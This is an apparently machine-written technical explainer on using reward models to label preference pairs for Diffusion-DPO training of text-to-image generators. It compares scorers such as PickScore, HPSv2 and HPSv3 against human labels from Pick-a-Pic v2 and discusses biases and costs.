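# Preference pairs ranked by reward models for aligning diffusion image generators

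## Diffusion models, preference training and learned image scorers

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Most open generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned web images, which teaches them what pictures look like but not which pictures people prefer. A shorter second stage, preference training, is meant to teach them this. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two images for the same prompt, with one marked preferred and the other rejected. People can mark the images, but each pair adds to the cost. A learned image scorer, or reward model, can also mark them. It takes an image and usually its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict human preference or how well the image fits the prompt.

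When a scorer replaces the rater, a team collects prompts, uses a generator to produce several candidates for each one, and runs the scorer on them all. It then creates synthetic labels by marking a high-scoring candidate as preferred and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The team stores these pairs as a fixed dataset and does not use the scorer again during training.

Other methods use the scorer during training. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) score images that the generator produces during training and pass the scorer's gradient directly back into the generator. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues object that such gradient methods suffer from mode collapse, in which the outputs shrink to a narrow range. They propose Diffusion-DPO, which needs only the stored preference pairs.

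### The denoising error

A diffusion generator makes pictures by removing noise. To train it, software takes an image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, picks a time step $t$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks relative to $\sigma_t$, so that small values of $t$ leave a slightly grainy picture and large ones leave almost pure static. The network receives the noisy image, the time step and the prompt, and returns a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ at the noise. The denoising error is the squared distance between the noise and the guess:

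$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$$

Training lowers this error, averaged over images, time steps and noise samples. To produce a new image, the generator starts from random noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

A weighted average of the denoising error over all time steps also gives a bound on the log-probability that the generator assigns to an image. Roughly, the generator is likely to produce images that it denoises well. A flow-matching generator instead predicts the velocity that carries a sample along a path from noise to image, and its error is the squared distance between the true and predicted velocities.

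### From Bradley-Terry to Diffusion-DPO

The link between scores and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each image $x$ for a prompt $c$ has a hidden score $r(c, x)$, and the chance that a person prefers image $x^w$ (the winner) to image $x^l$ (the loser) depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

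If two images have the same reward score, each is equally likely to be preferred. An image that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

Researchers use this preference model in two ways. They train a scorer to make people's choices likely by minimising $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l))$ over their comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, applies the same formula to the generative model being trained.

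DPO starts from an older objective: raise the reward, but subtract a penalty, beta ($\beta$) times the statistical distance from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before preference training. This objective has a known best solution $p^*$, which assigns each image the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving for the reward gives

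$$r(c, x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The rescaling term $Z(c)$ would be hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both images in a pair share the prompt, so it drops out of the gap. Putting the generator under training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and inserting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

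The training objective replaces the reward with the amount by which the generator has raised or lowered an image's probability relative to the reference model.

A diffusion generator cannot compute $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ directly, because countless denoising paths lead to the same picture. Wallace and colleagues get round this in a few moves. They compare the probabilities of whole denoising paths instead of finished images. They then use Jensen's inequality to replace the whole path with one randomly chosen time step, which gives an upper bound on the loss. The remaining obstacle is that the bound calls for noisy images sampled backwards from the finished picture, which is intractable, so they approximate these by adding fresh noise to the picture. After some algebra the log-probabilities turn into denoising errors. Write $e_\theta$ for the error of the generator under training and $e_{\text{ref}}$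 for the error of the reference model, with $w$ and $l$ marking the preferred and the rejected image:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(-\beta\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Beta here absorbs the number of time steps and a weighting that is constant in practice.

The first bracket measures how much worse the generator has become than the reference model at denoising the preferred image, so a negative value means it has improved. The second bracket measures the same for the rejected image. Within each bracket, both networks work on the same image with the same noise, so a difficult image or noise sample raises both errors and largely cancels. The preference enters only through the labels $w$ and $l$, so if a scorer marks the wrong image as preferred, the loss trains the generator to favor that image just as strongly.

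Suppose, for example, the reference model has an error of 0.1200 on the preferred image and 0.1300 on the rejected one, and beta is 2,000. At the start of training, the generator is identical to the reference model, so both brackets are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

| Generator's error on the preferred image | Generator's error on the rejected image | Input to the sigmoid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
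| 0.1200 | 0.1300 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1198 | 0.1301 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| 0.1202 | 0.1299 | −0.6 | 1.037 |
| 0.1202 | 0.1305 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

The Diffusion-DPO loss falls when the generator gets better at the preferred image and worse at the rejected one, and it rises when the reverse happens. In the last row, the generator has got worse at both images, but by more on the rejected one, and the loss is exactly as low as in the row where it improved on the preferred image. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it doesn't prevent the generator from getting worse at both images.

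Beta sets how far the generator has to move. With the errors in the second row and a beta of 5,000, the input to the sigmoid would be 1.5 and the loss 0.201. The pair would already count as well separated, and the update it produces, with the learning rate adjusted for beta, would drop to about half. A large beta therefore keeps the generator close to the reference model. Wallace and colleagues make this adjustment by setting the learning rate in inverse proportion to beta. They found that beta values from 2,000 to 5,000 worked well, and used 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 for the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), both open generators.

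### The scorers

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used scorer that involves no preference ratings. It uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match web images with their captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into one vector each, and the score is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, with negative values set to zero. Hessel and colleagues designed it to grade captions, but it works equally well for measuring whether a picture fits a prompt.

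CLIP handles word order poorly and can confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) built VQAScore to deal with such prompts in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. VQAScore is the probability that a visual question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the prompt's text. Their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model that reads the image and question together. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that VQAScore distinguished generators less well when computed with CLIP-FlanT5 than with GPT-4o, although the trends agreed.

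The aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, scores images only on how good they look. It is a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image vector. LAION also tried deeper networks, some with slightly lower error, but chose the linear one because its developers thought its rankings looked best.

The other scorers learn from human comparisons of generated images. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on rankings by hired annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which was trained on the choices of people making images for themselves. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2. Its weights were later updated as HPSv2.1, but the figures below are for the original. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced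 MPS, which scores different qualities separately. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newest of these scorers, also called HPSv3.

| Scorer | Source | Backbone | Training data | Raters' task | Prompt seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Hessel and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million web image-caption pairs | None | Yes |
| LAION Aesthetics Predictor V2 | LAION | Linear layer on CLIP ViT-L/14 | AVA (250,000 photographs) and two other sets, SAC and LAION-Logos | Rate the look of an image (1 to 10 in AVA) | No |
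| ImageReward | Xu and colleagues | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, including a test portion | Rate fit to prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images | Yes |
| PickScore | Kirstain and colleagues | CLIP-H | 583,747 pairs from 37,523 prompts | Pick the better of two images for one's own prompt, or call a tie | Yes |
| HPSv2 | Wu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 pairs from 107,515 groups of four images | Rank the group by image quality and fit to prompt | Yes |
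| MPS | Zhang and colleagues | CLIP-H | 918,315 pairs, 20,000 of them held out | Score each image from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, fit to prompt and overall | Yes |
| VQAScore | Lin and colleagues | CLIP-FlanT5 | A 665,000-item mixture of public question-answering data | No preference ratings | Yes, as a question |
| HPSv3 | Ma and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.5 million pairs | Pick the better image on detail, artistry, looks and other qualities | Yes |

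The raters' instructions determine what "preferred" means when one image looks better and another fits the prompt better. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to choose a clearly more attractive, higher-fidelity image over one that matches the prompt better, and to decide by prompt match mainly when the images were about equally appealing. For a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, for example, their guidelines rank a well-drawn cat with elf ears above a blurred and malformed image. Ma and colleagues likewise warned raters "do not only consider the text and image correlation". HPSv2 and HPSv3 therefore score appeal first, even though both take the prompt as input, and a dataset that relies on either will probably have the same priorities.

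MPS scores each criterion separately, so one image in a pair can win on one criterion and lose on another. Zhang and colleagues describe each criterion with a list of words (such as light, colour and clarity for aesthetics) and use a mask so that the image features attend only to the parts of the prompt related to those words.

The number of annotators per judgment also varies. One annotator ranked each training group for HPSv2, while MPS averages three annotators per pair. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments for each of their newly annotated pairs and trained only on the pairs with a confidence above 95%. This filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes close calls, which are common when both candidates come from the same generator.

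The papers on PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS describe their training loss as a divergence between predicted and actual preferences, whereas Xu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry loss. Ma and colleagues show that for a pair with a clear winner, both reduce to $\log(1 + \exp(r_l - r_w))$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and loser. PickScore and MPS also train on ties, where the target is 0.5 for each image and the loss pulls the two scores together. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions, which raised accuracy on the team's own test set from 76.3% to 76.9%. The backbone made a far larger difference, since a CLIP model trained under the same conditions reached 63.5%.

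A Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores, so a scorer trained with it has an arbitrary zero point, and raw scores from different scorers cannot be compared directly. Average scores for generators range from about 23 to 28 on HPSv2 in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, from −1.24 to 0.26 on ImageReward in one test by Xu and colleagues, and from −0.24 to 10.55 on HPSv3.

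HPSv2 shrinks each image to 224 pixels a side and reads at most 77 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, so its labels don't reflect fine texture or the end of a long prompt. HPSv3 was trained on images at 448 pixels. The scorers also share training data. The training set for HPSv3 includes 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from the ImageReward data and 250,000 from the HPSv2 data. Because PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, its agreement with HPSv3 on a pair is not independent confirmation of the label.

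### Pick-a-Pic v2, the human-labelled benchmark

Researchers usually evaluate synthetic labels by comparing them with Pick-a-Pic v2, a human-labelled dataset. Kirstain and colleagues collected it through a free web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and this repeats until the user changes the prompt. The team recruited users through social media, required a Gmail or Discord login, capped the number of interactions and banned people who judged implausibly fast. Because the raters are the people who wanted the pictures, they know what their prompts were supposed to mean, which a hired annotator would have to guess.

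PickScore was trained on the first version of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Wallace and colleagues used the larger version 2 and removed ties, about 12% of the total, which left 851,293 pairs for 58,960 distinct prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt. The pairs were unevenly distributed across prompts in at least the first version, where Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of distinct prompts accounted for 34.9% of the examples. Because only the rejected image is replaced after each choice, a winning image can appear in several pairs in a row.

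The images come from generators of early 2023, mainly a beta version of SDXL and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Images from the finished SDXL already scored higher on PickScore than the preferred images in the dataset. Training SDXL to imitate those preferred images made it worse, but training it with Diffusion-DPO on the same pairs improved it. It could therefore learn from the contrast between two images even when neither was as good as its own output. Human judges preferred the tuned SDXL to the original 70.0% of the time on PartiPrompts, a standard set of prompts, and 64.7% of the time on the HPSv2 prompts.

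## Can a scorer's labels replace human labels?

Wallace and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2023. They kept the image pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 but replaced the users' choices with labels from a scoring model, marking the higher-scoring image in each pair as preferred. They made separate sets of labels with PickScore, HPSv2, a CLIP model and LAION's aesthetic predictor, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each set with Diffusion-DPO.

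The generator trained on PickScore labels did slightly better than the one trained on users' own choices. Five human judges compared pictures from each tuned generator with pictures from the original on PartiPrompts, and the majority decided each comparison. On general preference, the generator trained on PickScore labels won 63.3% of its comparisons, and the one trained on users' choices won 59.8%.

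The gap is small. With one comparison for each of the 1,632 prompts in PartiPrompts, it is only about twice its standard error. It also comes from comparing each tuned generator with the original, not with the other tuned one. The training settings may have differed too, since Wallace and colleagues used a beta of 5,000 with the PickScore labels but 2,000 for their main results with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The experiment is better evidence that PickScore labels can match human labels than that they beat them.

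The team reported only automated win rates for the other three scorers. HPSv2 labels, like PickScore labels, improved both visual appeal and fit to the prompt. CLIP labels mainly improved fit. Aesthetic labels raised aesthetic scores but lowered CLIP scores, since the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input and can give a high score to an attractive image that doesn't match it.

### Agreement with individual raters

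Wallace and colleagues also measured how often each scorer picks the same image as the user on the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation pairs. PickScore matched the user 64.2% of the time, HPS 59.3%, CLIP 57.1% and the aesthetic predictor 51.4%. Guessing would give 50%. PickScore's figure is probably too high, because its training data included these pairs.

At that rate, PickScore's label differs from the user's on roughly one pair in three. Random errors on that scale can remove most of the gain from training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, flipped a random share of the human labels in Pick-a-Pic v2 before training Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the original labels, the generator's average ImageReward score rose from −0.15 to 0.16. With 30% of the labels flipped, it rose only to −0.05, about a third of the gain. Early in training, a wrong label pushes the generator about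 as hard as a right one, but in the opposite direction, so flipping 30% of a perfect set of labels would leave a net push of 70 − 30, or 40% of the full one.

PickScore's disagreements with the users therefore can't be like random label flips. Many probably occur on pairs where the user's choice poorly reflected what most people prefer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed 25 people one such pair, for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right, but the dataset marks the right one as preferred.

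People are not very good at predicting each other's choices either. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers, who had not written the prompts, to guess which image the original user had picked or whether the user had called a tie. The guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random guessing. These figures give half credit when only the guess or only the user's answer is a tie, so they are not comparable with the 64.2% above. The test set has only 500 examples, so PickScore's lead could be chance. Still, a scorer that matches users about two thirds of the time does roughly as well as another person would.

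### Why a scorer can beat a single vote

PickScore gives an image the same score for a given prompt regardless of who is viewing it. If 70% of the training votes on similar pairs favor one kind of image, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that preference is 0.7. Relabelling then marks the higher-scoring image in each pair as preferred, so the new labels record only the majority's preference and omit the 30% of votes that disagreed.

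Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, 70% of people would prefer the same image. A dataset with one vote per pair will mark the majority's image as preferred in about 700 pairs. Now take a scorer that finds the majority's image 90% of the time. It agrees with a randomly chosen voter on only

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

or 66% of pairs, which looks poor. But it labels 900 pairs correctly, if "correctly" means siding with the majority, and its net push in that direction is 900 − 100 = 800 pairs, against 700 − 300 = 400 for the single votes.

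More generally, let $p$ be the share of people on the majority side and $q$ the scorer's chance of picking that side. The scorer agrees with a random voter at the rate

$$a = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

and it beats single votes when $q > p$. That is the same as $a > p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the right-hand side is the rate at which two random voters agree with each other. In the example, it is 58%. So a useful benchmark for a scorer is how often a second person would agree with the first, and not 100%. Real pairs vary in how contested they are, so this is only a rough guide.

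Diffusion-DPO can do some of this averaging itself, because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to the votes. Wallace and colleagues measured how well it does this by using their tuned generators as scorers, which compared the images in each pair by how much their denoising error had changed relative to the reference model. After training on the raw human labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 agreed with users on 60.8% of the validation pairs, below PickScore. SDXL agreed on 72.0%, well above PickScore. PickScore labels might therefore help SDXL less than they helped Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the team didn't test them on SDXL.

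### When the errors all point the same way

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pairs compare a realistic photograph with a glossy illustration, and most people prefer the photograph. The 90% scorer above could spread its errors evenly over all 1,000 pairs, or it could score the illustration higher in every one of these 100 pairs and be right on the rest.

| Labels | Right and wrong on the other 900 pairs | Right and wrong on the 100 photo pairs | Total right | Agreement with a random voter |
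|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single human votes | 630 and 270 | 70 and 30 | 700 | 58% |
| Scorer with scattered errors | 810 and 90 | 90 and 10 | 900 | 66% |
| Scorer that favors illustrations | 900 and 0 | 0 and 100 | 900 | 66% |

The two scorers have the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement with voters. On the photo pairs, however, the human votes give a net push of 40 pairs towards photographs, and the biased scorer gives a push of 100 pairs away from them. Collecting ten times as many pairs doesn't help, because the pushes become 400 and 1,000. Random errors partly cancel as a dataset grows, but more data only reinforces a systematic error. If photo pairs made up more than 30% of the dataset, the biased scorer would also do worse than single votes overall.

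In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model they used as a labeller. It tended to favor coherent content and consistent style, and it gave too little weight to prompt terms for photographic detail, such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". Human raters cared more about photorealism, even when an image missed some of the requested style.

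Overall accuracy can't reveal this kind of error. A team would have to group the disagreements between the scorer and the raters by image type and check whether they mostly go in the same direction.

### The human labour behind the labels

PickScore was trained on the choices of 4,375 Pick-a-Pic users, so when it relabels a pair, the new label is based on what those users chose on other pairs. Wallace and colleagues accordingly describe the relabelling as a form of data cleaning. Their experiment did not reduce human work, because the users had already cast the votes and PickScore needed those votes for training. A trained scorer reduces human work only when a team applies it to images that nobody has judged.

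Labelling a new set of images is harder than cleaning up an existing dataset. In the 2023 experiment by Wallace and colleagues, PickScore scored the kinds of prompts and images it had learned from. It probably hadn't memorised many individual votes, since it trained for 4,000 steps of 128 examples, less than one full pass through the data. But it had learned the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users and the typical flaws of the generators in the dataset. A newer generator makes different mistakes, which may be missing from a scorer's training data. The experiment therefore shows that PickScore can clean up Pick-a-Pic, but it is weaker evidence about labels for new images.

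Some newer scorers match human choices much more often. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested four scorers on pairs from Pick-a-Pic and a second dataset, Pick-High. CLIP matched the human choice 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP, 87.6% and 88.5%. However, ICT and Pick-High come from the same earlier work, so this test is also not fully independent of at least one of the two newer scorers. Agreement near 88% also suggests that many of these pairs were less contested than the typical Pick-a-Pic pair, for which people guessed another user's choice correctly only 68% of the time.

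### Later comparisons on the same images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues made a second like-for-like comparison on Pick-a-Pic v2. They labeled each pair by majority vote among PickScore, ImageReward, the aesthetic predictor, HPS and the original human label, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. The human label could decide a pair only when the four scorers split evenly, so the majority labels are close to fully synthetic. They also tested their own method, Adaptive-DPO, which keeps the human labels but gives less weight to pairs where the generator's implied preference repeatedly contradicts the label or fluctuates during training. The table gives average scores on the Pick-a-Pic validation prompts.

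| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 20.58 | 5.16 | 26.02 |
| Human labels | 0.16 | 21.05 | 5.31 | 26.43 |
| Majority of four scorers and the human label | 0.32 | 21.28 | 5.40 | 26.62 |
| Human labels, doubtful pairs given less weight | 0.43 | 21.35 | 5.44 | 26.76 |

The majority labels did better than the raw human labels on every measure, but the four scorers that graded the results also supplied four of the five votes. A generator trained on their votes should score well with them regardless of what people think of its images. The last row avoids this problem because its labels involved no scorer, and it has the highest scores of all. So at least part of the benefit of relabelling seems to come from weakening bad labels, which a team can do without a scorer.

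Other researchers use scorers to sort human labels without replacing all of them. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses PickScore to estimate how clear the preference is in each human-labelled pair, and selects training pairs partly on that basis. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace much of the noise in preference data to the single overall label, which hides conflicts between looks, detail and fit to the prompt. According to their project page, they treat pairs on which several scorers agree as clean and relabel the rest. A label from a single scorer can hide the same conflicts, since it also reduces several qualities to one winner.

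Human labels did better in a comparison by Pham and colleagues. They took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and trained generators either on human labels alone or on a mixture in which Qwen2.5-VL had labelled three quarters of the pairs. About 20 people then judged around 800 pairs of the generators' pictures without knowing which generator had made them. Leaving out ties, the judges preferred the generator trained only on human labels 56.3% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 51.5% to 60.9%). They also preferred it on visual quality (57.3%) and on following the prompt (58.6%).

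Qwen2.5-VL had agreed with the human labels on about 83% of these pairs, a much higher rate than PickScore's in the test by Wallace and colleagues, yet its labels still did harm. One likely reason is that Pham and colleagues had used PickScore to select the pairs, which removed many ambiguous ones and left less noise in the human labels to average out. This can't fully explain the result, because human labels also did better on a random sample of 5,000 pairs, although only PickScore and ImageReward were used to judge that comparison. The direction of the errors probably matters too. Qwen2.5-VL is also a different kind of labeller from PickScore, which had learned from these same users. On pairs from the HPSv2 dataset, where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people about 93% of the time, the gap between human labels and the mixture was smaller. SDXL scored 6.49 on HPSv3 with human labels and 6.38 with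 the mixture, compared with 7.01 and 6.71 on the Pick-a-Pic pairs.

Many other results do not isolate the effect of the labels. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Pick-a-Pic choices with graded PickScore labels, so that pairs with nearly equal scores have little influence. The resulting generator did better than earlier ones, but the method also changed how training estimates the noisy versions of each image, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

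Teams that build a new synthetic dataset usually replace the images along with the labels, so better images could account for any improvement. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, point out that both images in a Pick-a-Pic pair can be badly flawed, so even a perfect label may identify only the less flawed one. They paired real photographs with copies in which a weaker model had repainted the most prominent parts, and marked the photograph as preferred. Using only 512 such pairs and a first training stage that moved the generator towards real photographs, they achieved results comparable to conventional preference training. Their method needed no new preference votes, but it changed the images, the labels and the training together.

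## Producing the images to be ranked, and what it costs

Relabelling uses existing images, but a team tuning a newer generator usually has to make its own, because a scorer can only rank the images it is given. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) describe one such dataset, Syn-Pic, in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of the roughly 58,000 distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2, they produced one image with each of four open generators (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Sigma and Stable Cascade). That makes about 232,000 images, which they round up to 240,000. They then labelled the images with five scorers (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward).

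### Prompts

Syn-Pic reuses Pick-a-Pic's prompts, which reflect what real users ask for. This let Karthik and colleagues compare their results fairly with those of generators trained on Pick-a-Pic's human-labelled pairs. Syn-Pic has the same number of images for each distinct prompt, so a few prompts don't dominate it as they do Pick-a-Pic. The team lists the quantity and diversity of the prompts as a limitation, since anything that Pick-a-Pic's users seldom asked for is just as rare in Syn-Pic.

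Other teams choose prompts to fill such gaps. For HPDv3, the dataset behind the HPSv3 scorer, Ma and colleagues had a vision-language model describe good photographs and used the descriptions as prompts, so that the real photographs could be ranked against the generated images. They also added prompts written by Midjourney users. *ViPO* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a quota of 200,000 pairs for each of five categories: aesthetics, fit to the prompt, rendered text, people and composition. Many of the prompts for rendered text came from collections of book covers and movie posters.

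### Other generators or the generator's own images

Images from old generators become less useful for training. *Linear-DPO* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic v2 to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but newer HPDv3 images for SD3-Medium. Research on language models also supports using strong models to generate the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that results depend mostly on the quality of the preferred answer and less on that of the rejected one. This may not fully apply to images, since SDXL improved after training on Pick-a-Pic pairs in which both images were typically worse than its own output.

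A team can also produce all the images with the generator it is tuning by varying the random seed, which sets the starting noise. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach with human annotators. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) applies it to inpainting (filling in part of an image) and uses scorers to pair the highest-scoring result with the lowest. These pairs show mistakes the generator makes, but the preferred image can be no better than the best one the generator happens to produce.

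*Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, describes a mixture of the two. One image in each pair comes from a pool of high-quality images and the other from the generator being tuned, and several scorers pick the winner. Scorers including HPSv3, CLIP and PickScore had already filtered most of the pool, so the pool image probably wins most of the time.

To test the choice directly, Karthik and colleagues built a second version of Syn-Pic from SDXL images that differed only by seed, then tuned SDXL on each version. They evaluated the tuned models on DPG-Bench, a set of long prompts averaging 67 words. The DSG score measures prompt following by using a visual question-answering model to check the image against questions drawn from the prompt. Q-Align, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to rate aesthetics, scores visual quality from 0 to 1.

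| Candidates used to tune SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| SDXL only, different seeds | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
| Four generators | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

SDXL's own images gave about 80% of the improvement in DSG but only about 20% of that in Q-Align. One likely reason is that a new seed can easily change whether all the requested objects appear but has little effect on visual quality, which varies more between generators. The extra visual quality more likely came from PixArt-Sigma or Stable Cascade than from SD3-Medium, which scores only 0.67 on Q-Align, below the original SDXL. SD3-Medium follows prompts far better than SDXL, with a DSG score of 85.54, yet adding images from it and the other two generators raised SDXL's DSG score by less than one point.

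The test covers one generator and relies on automated measures, so it can't show whether people would notice the difference. Still, it suggests that a team with access to only one generator can improve how well that generator follows prompts.

### When the label gives away the generator

Mixing images from different generators lets a model fit many of the preference labels by learning which generator's style usually wins. Suppose the scorers rate Stable Cascade's image above SDXL's for 85 out of 100 prompts. Always choosing the image that looks like Stable Cascade's would then match 85% of the labels without judging the individual images. SDXL can lower its training loss on these pairs by getting better at denoising Stable Cascade's typical colors and textures and worse at denoising its own. SDXL's images improve if people like that look, but it may learn little about avoiding malformed hands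 or missing objects. Some of the Q-Align gain in Syn-Pic could come from this kind of style transfer.

A new scorer trained on the same pairs could take the same shortcut and learn to tell generators apart. Its accuracy would look good on similar pairs, but its scores would mean much less for two images from the same generator, where the shortcut doesn't help. Using candidates that differ only by seed avoids this problem.

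Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar effect in language models. They tuned six models with DPO on answers from different sources and measured how often harmful requests designed to bypass the models' safeguards succeeded. The safest models were tuned only on their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst. The least safe were tuned on pairs that combined one of their own answers with one from a stronger model or a person. With GPT-4o as the stronger model, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could easily separate preferred answers from rejected ones. Models tuned on answers pooled from several models and ranked by a reward model, as in Syn-Pic, fell in between. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the source of the answers made almost no difference. Image quality may behave more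 like performance on those tests than like safety, so the safety results suggest only a possible risk for image generators.

Li and colleagues created an extreme case by shuffling the rejected images so that each preferred image was paired with a rejected one from a different prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 quickly became overconfident and learned to reproduce the preferred images instead of learning what made them better.

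*Di3PO* (2026) raises the broader objection that when backgrounds or compositions differ within a pair, the label doesn't show the generator which difference determined the ranking. This also applies to pairs generated by changing only the seed, because a new seed usually changes the composition. Pairs that differ in a single detail would avoid the problem, but they are harder to produce.

A team that mixes generators can at least count how often each one wins. If one generator nearly always wins, pairs that include it reveal little beyond which generator made the preferred image. The team can then drop some of those pairs or compare that generator's images with each other.

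### Number of candidates, resolution and sampling

A prompt with $k$ candidate images gives $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs, so four images give six. Syn-Pic's 58,000 prompts therefore give about 348,000 pairs. Each image appears in three of its prompt's six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence, and misjudging one image can mislabel all three.

More candidates also widen the gap between the best and worst scores. The table gives the expected gap in standard deviations, assuming that the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve. The costs are based on 0.08 cents per image, the rate implied by Syn-Pic's budget.

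| Candidates per prompt | Pairs per prompt | Expected gap, best to worst | Images for 58,000 prompts | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 116,000 | $93 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.06 | 232,000 | $186 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.85 | 464,000 | $371 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 6.07 | 29 million | $23,200 |

Going from two candidates to four almost doubles the gap, but going from four to eight adds less than 40%. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) generates up to 500 images per prompt, which is practical only for a small set of prompts. When people do the judging, even a few candidates produce too many pairs. *DyCoRM* (2026) describes a human-labelled dataset with five or six images per prompt, drawn from a pool of 14 generators. Each prompt therefore has 10 or 15 possible pairs, of which the team used only five to seven.

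Resolution matters more for training than for labelling. HPSv2 shrinks its input, so it receives much the same picture whether the original had 512 pixels a side or 1,024, but the generator trains on the images at full size. Pick-a-Pic's images measure 512 to 768 pixels a side, while SDXL and most later generators produce 1,024. Training these generators on enlarged older images would teach them to denoise blurred detail. A 1,024 × 1,024 image has four times as many pixels as a 512 × 512 one, so it takes more computing to produce and to train on.

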